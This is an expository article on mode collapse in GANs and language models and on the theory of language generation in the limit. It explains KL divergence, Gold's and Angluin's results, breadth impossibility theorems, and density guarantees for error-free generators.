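# Mode collapse in theories of generation and in real generative models

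## What is mode collapse, and how do theorists model generation?

Mode collapse is the failure of a generative model to reproduce the variety of the examples it learned from. A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and makes new ones. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a probability distribution, a kind of outcome that occurs often. A collapsed model keeps producing a few of these and produces the rest rarely or never. The term spread with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers now use the term for language models as well.

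Stacked MNIST is a common small test for image generators. Each picture in the dataset combines three handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, one each in its red, green and blue layers. This gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations, all equally common in the data. A separate network that reads digits counts how many of them a generator makes. *PacGAN* (2017) reports 99 for DCGAN, an early GAN design. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues tested a small newer network with two versions of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The network made 693 combinations with the classic GAN loss and all 1,000 with a modified loss that compares fake pictures with real ones in pairs.

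The language example requires no dataset. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree in one word, eight times each, and 95% of the answers were "oak". In an older survey of American students, 31% listed oak first, though the comparison is rough because the students were naming as many trees as they could. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

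These two cases may have a common cause, or they may be largely unrelated problems with the same name. One suspicion is that a generator can avoid errors only by narrowing its output. If it makes errors whenever its output differs from familiar examples, it can make fewer by staying closer to those examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a language model that never makes anything up because its only output is "I am a language model". Several theorems develop this idea, and some seem to imply that every error-free generator is limited to a tiny part of what it should be able to produce.

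Narrowness may instead come from the losses, data and rewards that developers use in training, rather than being forced by the demand to avoid errors. The Stacked MNIST result gives this explanation some support, since changing the loss was enough to recover 307 missing combinations.

In theories of generation, validity means that a generator's outputs are correct. Theorists call an invalid output a hallucination, though for deployed chatbots the word usually means plausible false text. Breadth is how much of the correct material the generator produces, and mode collapse is a failure of breadth. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026) still opens with the question of whether a generator has to sacrifice breadth to ensure validity. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, describe the prediction that collapse is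 inevitable as "perhaps increasingly out of step with empirical reality".

### Outputs that never appear and outputs that rarely appear

"Collapsed" has two meanings, and people switch between them without saying so. One is missing support, where the generator gives some outputs probability zero. A distribution's support is the set of outputs with probability above zero. The other is concentrated probability, where some outputs are possible but rare because nearly all the probability is on others.

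Suppose the target distribution P has four modes, each with probability 1/4. Generator A always produces the first mode, so it misses three quarters of the target's support. Generator B covers the full support, but it produces the first mode 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. Ten outputs from B will all be the first mode in about 74% of cases (0.97 to the tenth power), and in those cases an observer can't tell B from A.

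The standard measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖G) = Σ P(x) ln [ P(x) / G(x) ]

This measure is the average natural logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under P and its probability under G, with each output weighted by how often P produces it. It is measured in nats, and is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and G changes the result, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, but this asymmetry is useful here.

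For generator A, three of the four modes have P(x) = 1/4 and G(x) = 0, so the ratio P(x)/G(x) is infinite there, which makes KL(P‖G) infinite. A single missing mode would have been enough. KL(G‖P) averages over what G produces, so the missing modes carry no weight. Since G produces only the first mode, KL(G‖P) is ln(1 ÷ 1/4) = ln 4, about 1.39 nats.

For generator B, KL(P‖G) is ¼ ln(0.25/0.97) + ¾ ln(0.25/0.01), or about 2.08 nats, which is high but finite. KL(G‖P) is about 1.22 nats. The gap between the two generators is therefore infinite under KL(P‖G) but small under KL(G‖P).

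Papers on Stacked MNIST report KL(G‖P), where P is the even spread over the thousand combinations. The score reflects both missing combinations and unequal frequencies among those that appear. If DCGAN had produced its 99 combinations equally often, it would have scored ln(1000/99), or 2.31 nats. *PacGAN* lists its score as 3.40, which is what an even spread over only about 33 combinations would give. So most combinations were absent, and the frequencies of the rest were very unequal. Huang and colleagues counted 693 combinations under the classic loss. An even spread over 693 would score 0.37, but they measured 0.93, equivalent to an even spread over about 400. With all 1,000 combinations present, the score fell to 0.08, so the frequencies were still slightly uneven.

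An output's absence from a finite sample doesn't prove that the output is impossible. The test in *PacGAN* draws 26,000 pictures, or about 26 per combination if the generator covers them evenly. A combination with a probability of one in 100,000 would usually not appear in a sample of that size, so the test would count it as missing.

With language models, the second meaning is nearly always the relevant one. At each step, a language model ordinarily gives every word in its vocabulary some probability above zero, so it can produce any text unless the sampling procedure excludes unlikely words. Parikh found "orange" in only 3 of 828 answers to a request for a fruit. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) found a similar pattern in 1.1 million poems they collected from 16 models. Every model could rhyme at least 3,794 different words, but "light" appeared in more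 than 40% of each model's poems.

Theorists often use "mode collapse" to mean that a generator leaves out some correct outputs entirely. Kalavasis and colleagues say a generator has breadth if the probability that its support, the set of strings it can produce, contains every unseen correct string approaches one as the training data grow. They say that a generator without breadth suffers from mode collapse. By that definition, a generator that forever leaves out a single correct string has collapsed, but one that outputs "oak" 95% of the time and spreads the remaining 5% over every other tree has full breadth. A theorem about missing strings therefore need not apply to collapse onto a few common outputs.

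### The generation game

The relevant theorems concern a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). A language in this game is a set of strings, such as the set of grammatical English sentences or the set of true statements, in which case every string outside it is a falsehood. The elements don't have to be text, and most of the worked examples use whole numbers because they are easier to picture.

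Two players, an adversary and a generator, start with a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, .... The list can be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3, ... without leaving any out. Each language is also infinite, so that the generator can't run out of new strings. The adversary secretly picks one of the candidates as the target, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order. It may repeat strings and hold some back for a very long time, but it must eventually reveal every string in K.

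After the adversary reveals each string, the generator outputs one of its own. The output succeeds if it belongs to K and the adversary hasn't shown it yet. Let S_t be the set of strings shown by step t. The generator *generates in the limit* if, from some finite step t* onward, its output at each step t is in K but not in S_t. Some later papers, including the one by Ganju and colleagues, also forbid the generator to repeat its earlier outputs. This makes little difference to what is possible, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that a small change to their method avoids repeats.

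The generator gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. It can check whether a string belongs to L₅ or to L₉₀, but it can't check whether the string belongs to K, because it isn't given K's position on the list. The step t* can depend on the target and on the order of the examples, so the generator may have made its last error with no way to detect this.

The game also involves no probabilities. Explanations of why language models work usually appeal to statistical regularities in text, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan wanted to see how much is possible without them. In their game, an adversary can present the training data in the worst possible order.

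### Naming the language and speaking it

The game is a variation on one that E. Mark Gold studied in 1967. In Gold's game, the learner faces the same adversary and the same kind of list, but must guess a language at each step by giving its number. The learner *identifies K in the limit* if, from some finite step on, every guess is correct.

With only two candidate languages, this is a small change. Suppose one language contains all strings and the other contains only strings of even length. The learner can guess the even-length language until a string of odd length appears, then switch permanently to the other. Its guess is eventually correct, but no fixed number of examples is enough to be certain, because the adversary can always delay the first odd-length string.

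With infinitely many candidates, the learner can fail. Gold proved that identification is impossible even for the regular languages, which are those a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections a learner can identify, and few of them are interesting.

A collection of number sets from Ganju and colleagues makes it easy to see what goes wrong. Cut the positive whole numbers into blocks, where block m runs from 2^m to 2^(m+1) − 1:

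- block 0 is 1
- block 1 is 2, 3
- block 2 is 4, 5, 6, 7
- block 3 is 8 to 15, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before.

The language L^j (j is a label, not a power) contains every number in the blocks up to j, and only the first number of each later block. So L^1 is 1, 2, 3, followed by 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, and L^2 is 1 to 7, followed by 8, 16, 32 and so on. Each language contains the one before it. The collection also includes the largest language, L^∞, which contains all the positive whole numbers.

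All the languages below L^∞ are very sparse. Among the first million numbers, L^3 has 31 members: the numbers from 1 to 15 and the sixteen powers of two from 16 to 524,288. L^10 has 2,056, about 0.2% of the million. For each of these languages, the share goes to zero as the range grows.

Suppose the target is L^∞ and the adversary has revealed 3, 12 and 100. The largest, 100, is in block 6, which runs from 64 to 127. L^6 contains everything up to 127, so it fits all three examples. A next example of 200 would rule out L^6, but L^7 would fit. The largest number in any finite sample lies in some block m, and L^m contains the whole sample. **So no finite sample can rule out every L^j.** And if the target is L^6, no amount of evidence will rule out L^∞, because every example the adversary can show belongs to both.

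An adversary can use this to defeat any learner. It starts by listing the numbers 1 to 3, and then 4, 8, 16 and so on, as if the target were L^1. The learner must eventually guess L^1, because otherwise it would fail if L^1 were the target. The adversary then fills in the rest of block 2 and continues as if the target were L^2. When the learner guesses L^2, the adversary fills in block 3, and so on forever. Every block eventually gets filled, so the adversary lists all the numbers and the target is L^∞, but the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely many times. A learner that always guesses L^∞ avoids these errors, but it is wrong forever whenever the target is one of the smaller languages.

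Generation is much easier for the same collection. Every power of two is the first number of its block, so it belongs to every candidate language. A generator that always outputs a power of two that hasn't appeared yet is correct from the first step, whatever the target language is, without having to identify it.

### What is always possible

The blocks are convenient because all the candidates share an infinite core of numbers, but many collections have no such core. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which each language is an arithmetic progression (say 5, 8, 11, 14, ...) together with some finite set of stray numbers. Any finite sample could consist entirely of strays. So for any number that hasn't appeared yet, some candidate fits the sample and leaves that number out, which means no output is ever guaranteed to be safe.

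The generator can still succeed. It takes the two largest numbers shown so far, i and j, and outputs j + (j − i), the next number at the same spacing. There are only finitely many strays, so the two largest numbers will eventually both come from the progression, and from then on the output will too. Before that point its outputs may be wrong, and it has no way to determine when that point has been reached.

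That trick depends on the details of the collection, and the obvious general strategy, generating from the first candidate on the list and moving to the next only when an example contradicts it, fails. If L^∞ comes before L^3 on the list and the target is L^3, no example will contradict L^∞, so the generator will stay there and output numbers like 17, 18 and 19 forever, all of them errors.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main theorem is that a single algorithm generates in the limit for every countable collection of infinite languages, whatever the target in the collection and whatever order the adversary presents it in. Roughly, the algorithm works by moving to smaller and smaller candidate languages. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) strengthened the guarantee by showing that every countable collection has a generator for which the number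 of different examples needed depends on the target, but not on the order in which the adversary shows them.

Countability is a weak requirement. Anything with a finite description, such as a grammar or a computer program, can go on a numbered list, so the theorem covers every language a program could define. Generation in this sense is possible for every countable collection, even though identification fails for most interesting ones.

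Generation in this sense requires new strings from K but sets no minimum on how much of K they cover. As *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) notes, a generator can meet the requirement from an arbitrarily small part of the target, as long as that part is infinite. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) accordingly ranks generation as easiest and identification as hardest, with generation that has some breadth in between. The powers-of-two generator achieves only the easiest of these. When the target is L^∞, all of the first million numbers are correct answers, but the generator will produce at most 20 of them, however long the game goes on.

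## Why can a generator not cover a whole language without errors?

The powers-of-two generator covers very little, but it wasn't designed for coverage. The output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm also narrows. At step t, the algorithm takes the first t candidates on the list and discards any that don't contain every string shown so far. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it lies inside every remaining candidate earlier on the list. The algorithm outputs an unseen string from the last critical candidate.

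This is safe in the long run. The examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain the whole target, so the target becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical candidate further down the list is then a subset of the target, so all its strings are correct.

The block example shows how much of the target the generator can miss. Here the target L^∞ is first on the list, followed by L^1, L^2 and so on, and the adversary counts 1, 2, 3, .... After 100 examples, the last critical candidate is L^6, whose unseen members are 101 to 127 and then 128, 256, 512 and so on. Up to one million, that makes 40 numbers, when 999,900 would be correct. After 1,000 examples, the last critical candidate is L^9, which has only 33 unseen members up to one million.

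Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this. Two groups answered independently in 2024, and both answers were negative.

### What full breadth requires

A single output per step has no breadth to measure, so Kalavasis and colleagues change the game slightly and let the generator produce a probability distribution over strings at each step. In effect, training could stop at any step and users could sample from the resulting distribution indefinitely.

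Write supp(G_t) for the support at step t, and K \ S_t for the strings of the target that the adversary hasn't shown yet. A generator has full breadth, without errors, if from some finite step on

supp(G_t) = K \ S_t.

A string in the generator's support that is not in the language is a hallucination, and a string in the language that is missing from the support is mode collapse. Whether the generator may also repeat its examples makes no real difference, because a simple conversion turns either kind of generator into the other.

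The definition comes from research on GANs, where Arjovsky and Bottou described mode collapse as KL(P‖G) going to infinity. As the four-mode example showed, this happens if G misses even one output that P can produce. Validity corresponds to the reverse divergence, KL(G‖P), which is infinite if G can produce even one string that P can't.

As the "oak" example showed, this definition requires a generator to be able to produce every unseen string in the language, but not with any particular frequency. The generator also doesn't have to produce strings that the adversary has already shown. Suppose the target is L^3. The adversary eventually shows every number from 1 to 15, and from then on the unseen part of L^3 consists only of powers of two. If the powers-of-two generator gives every unseen power of two some probability, it now has full breadth. The same happens for every L^j with finite j,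 so this generator fails only on L^∞. A generator that can output every unseen number has full breadth on L^∞ but never stops making errors on the smaller languages. The remaining question is whether a cleverer generator can succeed on all of them.

### Angluin's condition

Angluin's 1980 condition for identification also determines when full breadth is possible. A collection satisfies it if every language L in the collection has a *tell-tale*, which is a finite set T of strings from L such that no other language in the collection both contains T and lies entirely inside L.

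Guessing too large a language is the only mistake a learner can never detect from correct examples. Tell-tales let the learner avoid it. Once all of T has appeared, no smaller candidate inside L contains every example seen so far, so the learner can guess L without the risk that it is too large.

In the block collection, the single number 9 is a tell-tale for L^3, because L^1 and L^2 contain 8 but not 9. In general, the second number of block j is a tell-tale for L^j. But L^∞ has no tell-tale, since every finite set of numbers fits inside some L^m, and this alone makes the whole collection fail the condition. Without L^∞, a learner could always guess the smallest L^j that fits and would eventually be right.

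When the learner is a computer program, the tell-tales must exist and the program must also have a procedure that lists them. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can do without this procedure if it can check whether one candidate lies inside another.

When a collection is identifiable, full breadth is easy to achieve, because the generator can identify the target language K and then give every unseen string of K some probability. It is harder to prove that full breadth is impossible for every other collection.

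### The proof on the blocks

Suppose some generator achieves full breadth on every language in the block collection. The adversary knows how this generator works, so it can reuse the plan that defeats learners in Gold's game. The only change is that it waits for the generator's support to match a language, rather than for a learner to guess one.

In stage 1, the adversary starts listing L^1, which is 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Since L^1 could be the target, the generator's support must equal the unseen part of L^1 at some step t₁. At that step the generator can't output 5.

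**Stage 2.** The adversary shows 5, 6 and 7, which completes block 2, and goes back to listing powers of two. Everything shown so far belongs to L^2, so this is a valid way to list L^2. At some later step t₂, the support must therefore equal the unseen part of L^2, so the generator can't output 9 at that step.

In stage j, the adversary completes block j and lists powers of two until the support equals the unseen part of L^j. At that step, t_j, the generator can't output the second number of block j + 1. The adversary then starts stage j + 1.

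If the support never matches at some stage, the adversary stays at that stage forever. The target is then L^j, and the generator has failed on it. If the support matches at every stage, the adversary completes every block and so lists every positive whole number, which makes the target L^∞. But at each of the steps t₁, t₂, t₃, ..., the generator could not output a number that was both correct and unseen. Full breadth allows only finitely many such steps, so the generator fails on L^∞. Every generator therefore fails on at least one language in the collection.

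The failures on L^∞ are severe while they last. At t₁₀, the support and the examples together make up L^10, which contains only 2,056 of the first million numbers. The adversary can make each narrow period as long as it likes by listing more powers of two before moving on.

### From the blocks to every unidentifiable collection

The same plan works whenever Angluin's condition fails. Some language L* then has no tell-tale, so every finite set of strings from L* is contained in a smaller candidate language within L*.

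The adversary fixes an order for the strings of L* and shows the first one. It picks a smaller candidate containing that string and lists the candidate's strings, in the order they have in L*, until the generator's support matches the candidate. It then shows the strings of L* that it skipped. If it hasn't skipped any, it continues through L* until it has shown one that the smaller candidate lacks. The strings shown so far are a finite set, so another smaller candidate contains them all, and the adversary repeats the procedure with that one. Either the adversary keeps listing one candidate that the generator never matches, or it lists all of L* while the support keeps matching smaller candidates.

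Charikar and Pabbaraju first used a staged adversary of this kind against the collection consisting of the set of all integers and every "half-line" −i, −i + 1, −i + 2, .... They later extended the argument to every collection without tell-tales, and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved the same general result at about the same time in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*. Full breadth is possible in the limit exactly when the collection satisfies Angluin's condition, so it is as hard as identifying the language.

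This excludes most interesting collections, including the regular languages. It doesn't exclude finite collections, because they are all identifiable, so the difficulty arises only when there are infinitely many candidate languages.

The proof uses only the fact that a generator can't have full breadth for two different languages at the same time. The same limit applies to any other goal that a generator can't meet for two languages at once. For example, if the collection fails Angluin's condition, no generator can even guarantee that it will end up with lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on the target than on every other candidate.

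### Random examples

In practice, nobody feeds training text to a model in a malicious order, so *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis et al.) replaces the adversary with random sampling. The training set consists of n strings drawn independently from a fixed distribution whose support is K. The error is the probability that the generator's support differs from the unseen part of K, and full breadth requires this error to go to zero as n grows.

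Random sampling doesn't help, because a distribution can be chosen to mislead the generator as an adversary would. Suppose a generator succeeds on every L^j. We start with a distribution on L^1 and find a sample size at which the generator's support probably matches L^1. We then add the rest of block 2 to the distribution, with so little probability that a sample of that size will probably contain none of it. Next we find a larger sample size at which the generator's support probably matches L^2, add the rest of block 3 with even less probability, and continue in the same way. The final distribution covers every positive whole number, but at each chosen sample size the generator's support probably matches a smaller language, so its error on L^∞ doesn't go to zero.

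The random setting also makes it possible to ask how quickly a generator improves. Kalavasis and colleagues say that a generator learns at rate R if its error is at most C · R(c · n), where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. Their results separate three cases:

- Without breadth, every countable collection has a generator that learns at the exponential rate e^(−n). Apart from trivial collections, nothing faster is possible.
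- With full breadth, an identifiable collection has a generator that is almost as fast. Its rate is e^(−g(n)), where g can be any function that grows more slowly than n.
- With full breadth and a collection that isn't identifiable, there is no rate at all. For every generator covered by the theorem, some distribution keeps the error from going to zero, however much data there is.

So breadth requires little extra data when it is possible, and no amount of data is enough when it isn't. The rates don't determine how many examples a particular language requires, though. A distribution with many very rare strings can make c tiny, so even an exponential curve falls slowly.

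### Does the theorem cover language models?

The original theorem applied only to generators with *decidable membership*, which means that some procedure can determine, for any string, whether the generator could ever output it. The procedure must exist, but nobody has to know it or run it.

The proof needed the condition because it works by turning a generator with full breadth into a learner that identifies the target. If the generator's support matches the target, a membership test for the support also shows which strings are *not* in the target, so the learner can rule out candidates that are too large. The generator's outputs alone don't allow this, since they are just more correct examples, which the learner gets anyway. With the test, the learner would identify a collection that is unidentifiable by Angluin's theorem, so the generator can't exist.

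Any program that writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time satisfies the condition, as long as each step finishes. To test a string, one multiplies the probabilities that the program gives to its successive tokens, including the end-of-text marker. The program can output the string if the product is above zero. The test still works if the sampling procedure sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, or if the model consults another program between tokens, so today's language models satisfy the condition. Some other generators have no such test, because testing them would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no program can do.

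In their later paper, Kalavasis and colleagues removed the condition from both the adversarial and random versions, so the impossibility now holds for every kind of generator. The argument therefore no longer depends on the model being a token-by-token program. This does not settle whether the theorem's other assumptions fit deployed models.

### Weaker versions of breadth

Failing a generator over one missing string seems harsh, and there are several weaker definitions of breadth. A second collection from Charikar and Pabbaraju is useful for comparing them. It contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. No finite sample can show that no integer is missing, so the set of all integers has no tell-tale and full breadth is impossible. But a generator that fails on this collection needs to be wrong about only one integer.

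Charikar and Pabbaraju define *exhaustive generation* by supposing that the examples stop at some late step and the generator continues alone. It may make finitely many more errors, but the examples, its earlier outputs and its future outputs must together cover all of K. For the missing-integer collection, the generator can do this without learning anything from the examples. It can output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, which covers every integer with at most one error.

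Kalavasis and colleagues introduced *approximate breadth*, which requires the generator to make no errors from some step on but lets its support leave out finitely many strings of the target. One way to achieve it here is to let the support at step t be every integer more than t away from zero. Once t reaches the missing integer's distance from zero, the generator can't make an error, and it leaves out only the finitely many integers from −t to t.

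Neither definition makes full coverage possible for the blocks. Each L^j lacks infinitely many of the numbers in L^∞, so whenever the staged adversary has forced the generator's support down to L^j, with at most finitely many differences, the generator still misses infinitely many correct numbers. Randomizing the generator's choices doesn't help either. For the half-lines, Charikar and Pabbaraju show that no randomized algorithm can guarantee exhaustive generation with probability above one half at every late step.

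A collection allows these two kinds of breadth exactly when it satisfies a weaker form of Angluin's condition. Each language L must have a finite set T such that any candidate that contains T and lies inside L misses only finitely many strings of L. The missing-integer collection satisfies this condition, but the blocks and the regular languages don't.

*Unambiguous generation*, also from Kalavasis and colleagues, is as hard as generation with full breadth, even though it seems to be the easiest demand of all. The generator may keep making errors and omissions, provided that its support stays closer to K than to any other candidate, where the distance between two sets is the number of strings that belong to one but not the other. A support can be closest to only one candidate, so a generator that meets this demand has in effect singled out the target, and the argument for full breadth applies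 unchanged.

### Generators that settle down

Once developers stop training a model, its support stays fixed. The theoretical counterpart is a *stable* generator, whose support stops changing after some finite step.

Stability makes approximate breadth harder, as the missing-integer collection shows. The generator described above never settles, because it drops a few more integers from its support at every step. The adversary can force any successful generator to keep changing its support forever. It picks an unseen integer in the support and withholds it while listing the others. That integer could be the missing one, so the generator must eventually drop it. The adversary then shows that integer and withholds another. It can always find one, because the support lacks only finitely many integers and the adversary has shown only finitely many. It also works through the other integers in order,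 so it eventually lists every integer.

Kalavasis and colleagues worked out which collections allow each kind of breadth, with and without stability:

| Demand on the generator | Possible for | Possible for a stable generator |
|---|---|---|
| Full breadth | Collections that satisfy Angluin's condition | The same collections |
| Unambiguous generation | Collections that satisfy Angluin's condition | The same collections |
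| Approximate breadth | Collections that satisfy the weaker condition | Only those that satisfy Angluin's condition |
| Exhaustive generation | Collections that satisfy the weaker condition | Only those that satisfy Angluin's condition |
| No errors, with infinitely many correct strings in the support | Every countable collection | Some countable collections, but not all |

They also found that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does as well as these limits permit, if it can sample from the whole of the last critical candidate and can check whether one candidate lies inside another. It achieves full breadth wherever Angluin's condition holds and approximate breadth wherever the weaker condition holds. On all other countable collections it still stops making errors. So although it narrows on the blocks, no better algorithm could reach full or approximate breadth there.

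### Negative examples

All these impossibility results assume that the generator sees only correct strings. Gold showed in 1967 that a learner can identify any language in a countable collection if it sees both correct and incorrect strings, labeled as such. The learner goes through a list of the languages and guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong language ahead of the target differs from it on at least one string, and the label on that string eventually rules the language out.

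Suppose the target is L^3 and the list is L^∞, L^1, L^2, L^3 and so on. Labeling 17 as incorrect eliminates L^∞, which no correct example could have done. Labeling 5 and 9 as correct eliminates L^1 and L^2. The learner then reaches L^3 and never leaves it.

Kalavasis and colleagues extended this to random examples. With labels of both kinds, a generator can achieve full breadth without errors in the limit for every countable collection, and the error falls exponentially. They connect this to post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on ordinary text into an assistant, often using human ratings. The model learns what not to write from feedback at this stage, and they suggest that this feedback "can be crucial in reducing hallucinations while also limiting mode collapse".

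The theorem gives only modest support for that suggestion. It assumes that the labels are always right and that every string, correct or incorrect, has some chance of appearing with its label. Human ratings cover a small selection of a model's answers and reflect preferences as well as judgments of truth. If raters mark down a correct answer because it is dull or oddly phrased, their rating is a false label in the theorem's terms. Such feedback could stop a model from producing correct strings as easily as it removes errors. The theorem does establish that the obstacle to full breadth is a lack of information about what is wrong, which more correct text can't supply.

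### What the impossibility results leave open

Charikar and Pabbaraju call the trade-off between validity and breadth "inherent". That is true of the kinds of breadth that they and Kalavasis and colleagues defined, but those definitions don't distinguish large failures from small ones. Approximate breadth permits finitely many omissions, while the condition in the last row of the table is only that infinitely many correct strings remain. A generator that leaves out every millionth number of L^∞ fails approximate breadth, and so does one that can produce only powers of two. For the missing-integer collection, full breadth is impossible even though a generator may never have to leave out more than one correct unseen integer at a time.

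The definitions of full and approximate breadth also apply to the support at each step separately. On the blocks, the staged adversary confines the generator to a tiny part of L^∞ for long periods, but that part changes from stage to stage as new examples make new numbers safe to output. A generator that is narrow at every stage could still produce much of the language over the whole game, and these proofs do not limit that total.

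The theorems rule out complete coverage and coverage that misses only finitely many strings, but they don't show that a generator can produce only a small part of the language. Ganju and colleagues write that the early negative results seemed to imply an eventual decline to a "tiny sliver of the target language", but Kalavasis and colleagues themselves listed how much of the target a generator has to miss as an open problem. Later work measured the share of the language produced over the whole game and found that an error-free generator can reach one half.

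## How much of a language can an error-free generator cover?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan pointed out in 2024 that their algorithm may generate from ever "thinner" subsets of the target, and compared this to mode collapse. Velegkas, in *Trade-Offs Between Hallucinations and Mode Collapse in Language Generation*, says outright that the algorithm "suffers from mode-collapse". This is a fair description of the language the algorithm generates from at a given moment, but it can be badly wrong about everything the algorithm produces over the whole game.

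### Thin guesses and broad output

At step t, the algorithm's guess is the last critical candidate among the first t on the list, and it generates from that language. Each critical candidate is contained in the one before it. The algorithm can't detect when the target is among the first t candidates, so it keeps looking for smaller languages forever.

In the previous section's run on the blocks, the target is L^∞ and the adversary counts up from 1. Every guess after the first is one of the sparse languages L^j, so the algorithm has collapsed by the second step if we judge it by its guesses.

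The outputs, however, can include almost every number. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of the generator that always outputs the smallest number in its guess that neither player has produced. When the adversary shows 9, the guess becomes L^3 and the generator outputs 10. The adversary then shows 10 and the generator outputs 11, and this continues up to 15. L^3 is very sparse in the long run, but it contains all of block 3, so the generator can output each of the next few numbers. Over the whole game, the adversary is first to produce only 1 and the second number of each block from block 2 onward (5, 9, 17, 33 and so on), which makes 19 of the first million numbers. The generator produces all the others first.

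The reverse can happen too. Cai and colleagues give a collection in which L_i contains the numbers from 1 to i and every number from 2^i up. L_1 contains all the positive whole numbers, and L_5 contains 1 to 5 and everything from 32 up. The target is L_1, and the adversary again lists the numbers in order. After the adversary shows 5, the guess is L_5, and the smallest number left in it is 32. The adversary then shows 6, which is not in L_5, so the guess becomes L_6 and the generator outputs 64. The generator produces only powers of two, and there are 19 of these in the first million numbers.

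Yet every guess in this second example leaves out only finitely many correct numbers. If users could sample from the whole guess at each step, the algorithm would achieve approximate breadth, the second-strictest demand in the previous section. A generator's output can therefore cover almost none of the language even when its guesses are broad, or nearly all of it when its guesses are thin, so a theorem about the breadth of guesses doesn't determine the breadth of output, or vice versa.

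### Upper and lower density

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, proposed measuring the output directly. Fix an order for the strings of the target K, and write K[n] for the first n of them. Let O be the set of correct strings that the generator produces before the adversary shows them, over the whole infinite game. Among the first n strings, the generator covers the share

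|O ∩ K[n]| / n.

This share may keep rising and falling as n grows, so there are two measures:

- The lower density of O in K is the limit inferior of the share, which is the lowest level that it keeps returning to or approaching as n grows.
- The upper density is the limit superior, the highest such level.

For example, suppose a generator produces every number in blocks 0, 2, 4 and so on, and none in the odd-numbered blocks. By the end of block 4 it has covered 21 of the first 31 numbers. By the end of block 5 it has covered 21 of the first 63. The share keeps moving between about 2/3 and 1/3, so the upper density is 2/3 and the lower density is 1/3.

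Kleinberg and Wei note that similar examples can have an upper density close to one and a lower density close to zero. A generator can therefore have a high upper density even if it does well only at rare values of n. Lower density is the stricter test, and most later results use it.

The 2024 algorithm fails this test. In the second example above, the first n numbers contain only about log₂ n outputs, so even the upper density is zero. Kleinberg and Wei had already observed that such cases are easy to construct. They asked whether this was a flaw in one algorithm or unavoidable for any generator that makes no errors.

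### Why the adversary can always take half

No generator can guarantee a lower density above one half, even if it knows the target from the start. Suppose the only candidate is the set of positive whole numbers. The adversary and the generator take turns, and the adversary goes first, always showing the smallest number that neither has produced. So by the time they have produced all of the first n numbers, the adversary has produced at least half of them.

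The adversary must eventually show the generator's numbers as well. It can do this on increasingly rare turns, so the share the generator gains from them shrinks to zero.

This ceiling comes from the rule that each player produces one string per turn, not from uncertainty about the target or the need to avoid errors. If the generator produces C strings for every example, the same adversary can claim only one string in every C + 1, so the ceiling rises to C/(C + 1), or 90% when C is nine. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) gives C/(C + 1) as the best possible guarantee for C outputs per step.

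The coverage lost by avoiding errors is therefore the gap between this ceiling and what a generator can achieve without knowing the target. Kleinberg and Wei's first paper gave an algorithm that guarantees a lower density of at least 1/8 for every countable collection. For upper density, which is easier to guarantee, they came arbitrarily close to 1/2. Later the same year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the guarantee for lower density to 1/2.

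**By this measure, avoiding errors does not reduce the coverage a generator can guarantee.** A generator that must infer from examples which outputs are safe can guarantee the same share of the target language as one given that language from the start. This holds even for collections of languages where full and approximate breadth are impossible.

### The patient-scope algorithm

The original proofs of these guarantees are long. The first arranges the candidate languages in a topological space, and the second has the generator reserve batches of strings for later use. Cai and colleagues found a much shorter proof of the one-half guarantee, which also shows why the 2024 algorithm can fail. Two of them, Li and Zhang, have since written the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

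They track which player produces each number first. Suppose the guess already lies inside the target, and the generator always outputs the smallest number in the guess that neither player has produced. When the adversary produces a new number, there are two cases.

If the adversary's number is in the guess, it must be larger than the generator's last output, because otherwise the generator would have output it instead. So we can pair the adversary's number with a smaller one that the generator has already output. Among the first n numbers, these pairs therefore include at least as many of the generator's numbers as the adversary's.

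If the number is outside the generator's guess, the guess is wrong and the generator has to change it. Cai and colleagues call this a *switch loss*. The generator may have nothing to offset this loss, so the adversary can get ahead by more than a fixed amount only through switch losses.

On the blocks, switch losses are harmless. Each one happens when the adversary enters a block beyond any it has used before, so there are at most about 20 among the first million numbers, and the 2024 algorithm already guarantees one half. In the second collection, almost every number is a switch loss. L_5 lacks 6, L_6 lacks 7, and so on. The adversary shows each missing number just after the generator adopts the guess that lacks it.

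The generator adopts these guesses too quickly. Slowing the cut-off to a fixed schedule, such as one that grows like log t, doesn't solve the problem, because an adversary can choose a similar collection for any such schedule. Cai and colleagues instead make the wait depend on how often the guess has changed, and let the cut-off move back as well as forward.

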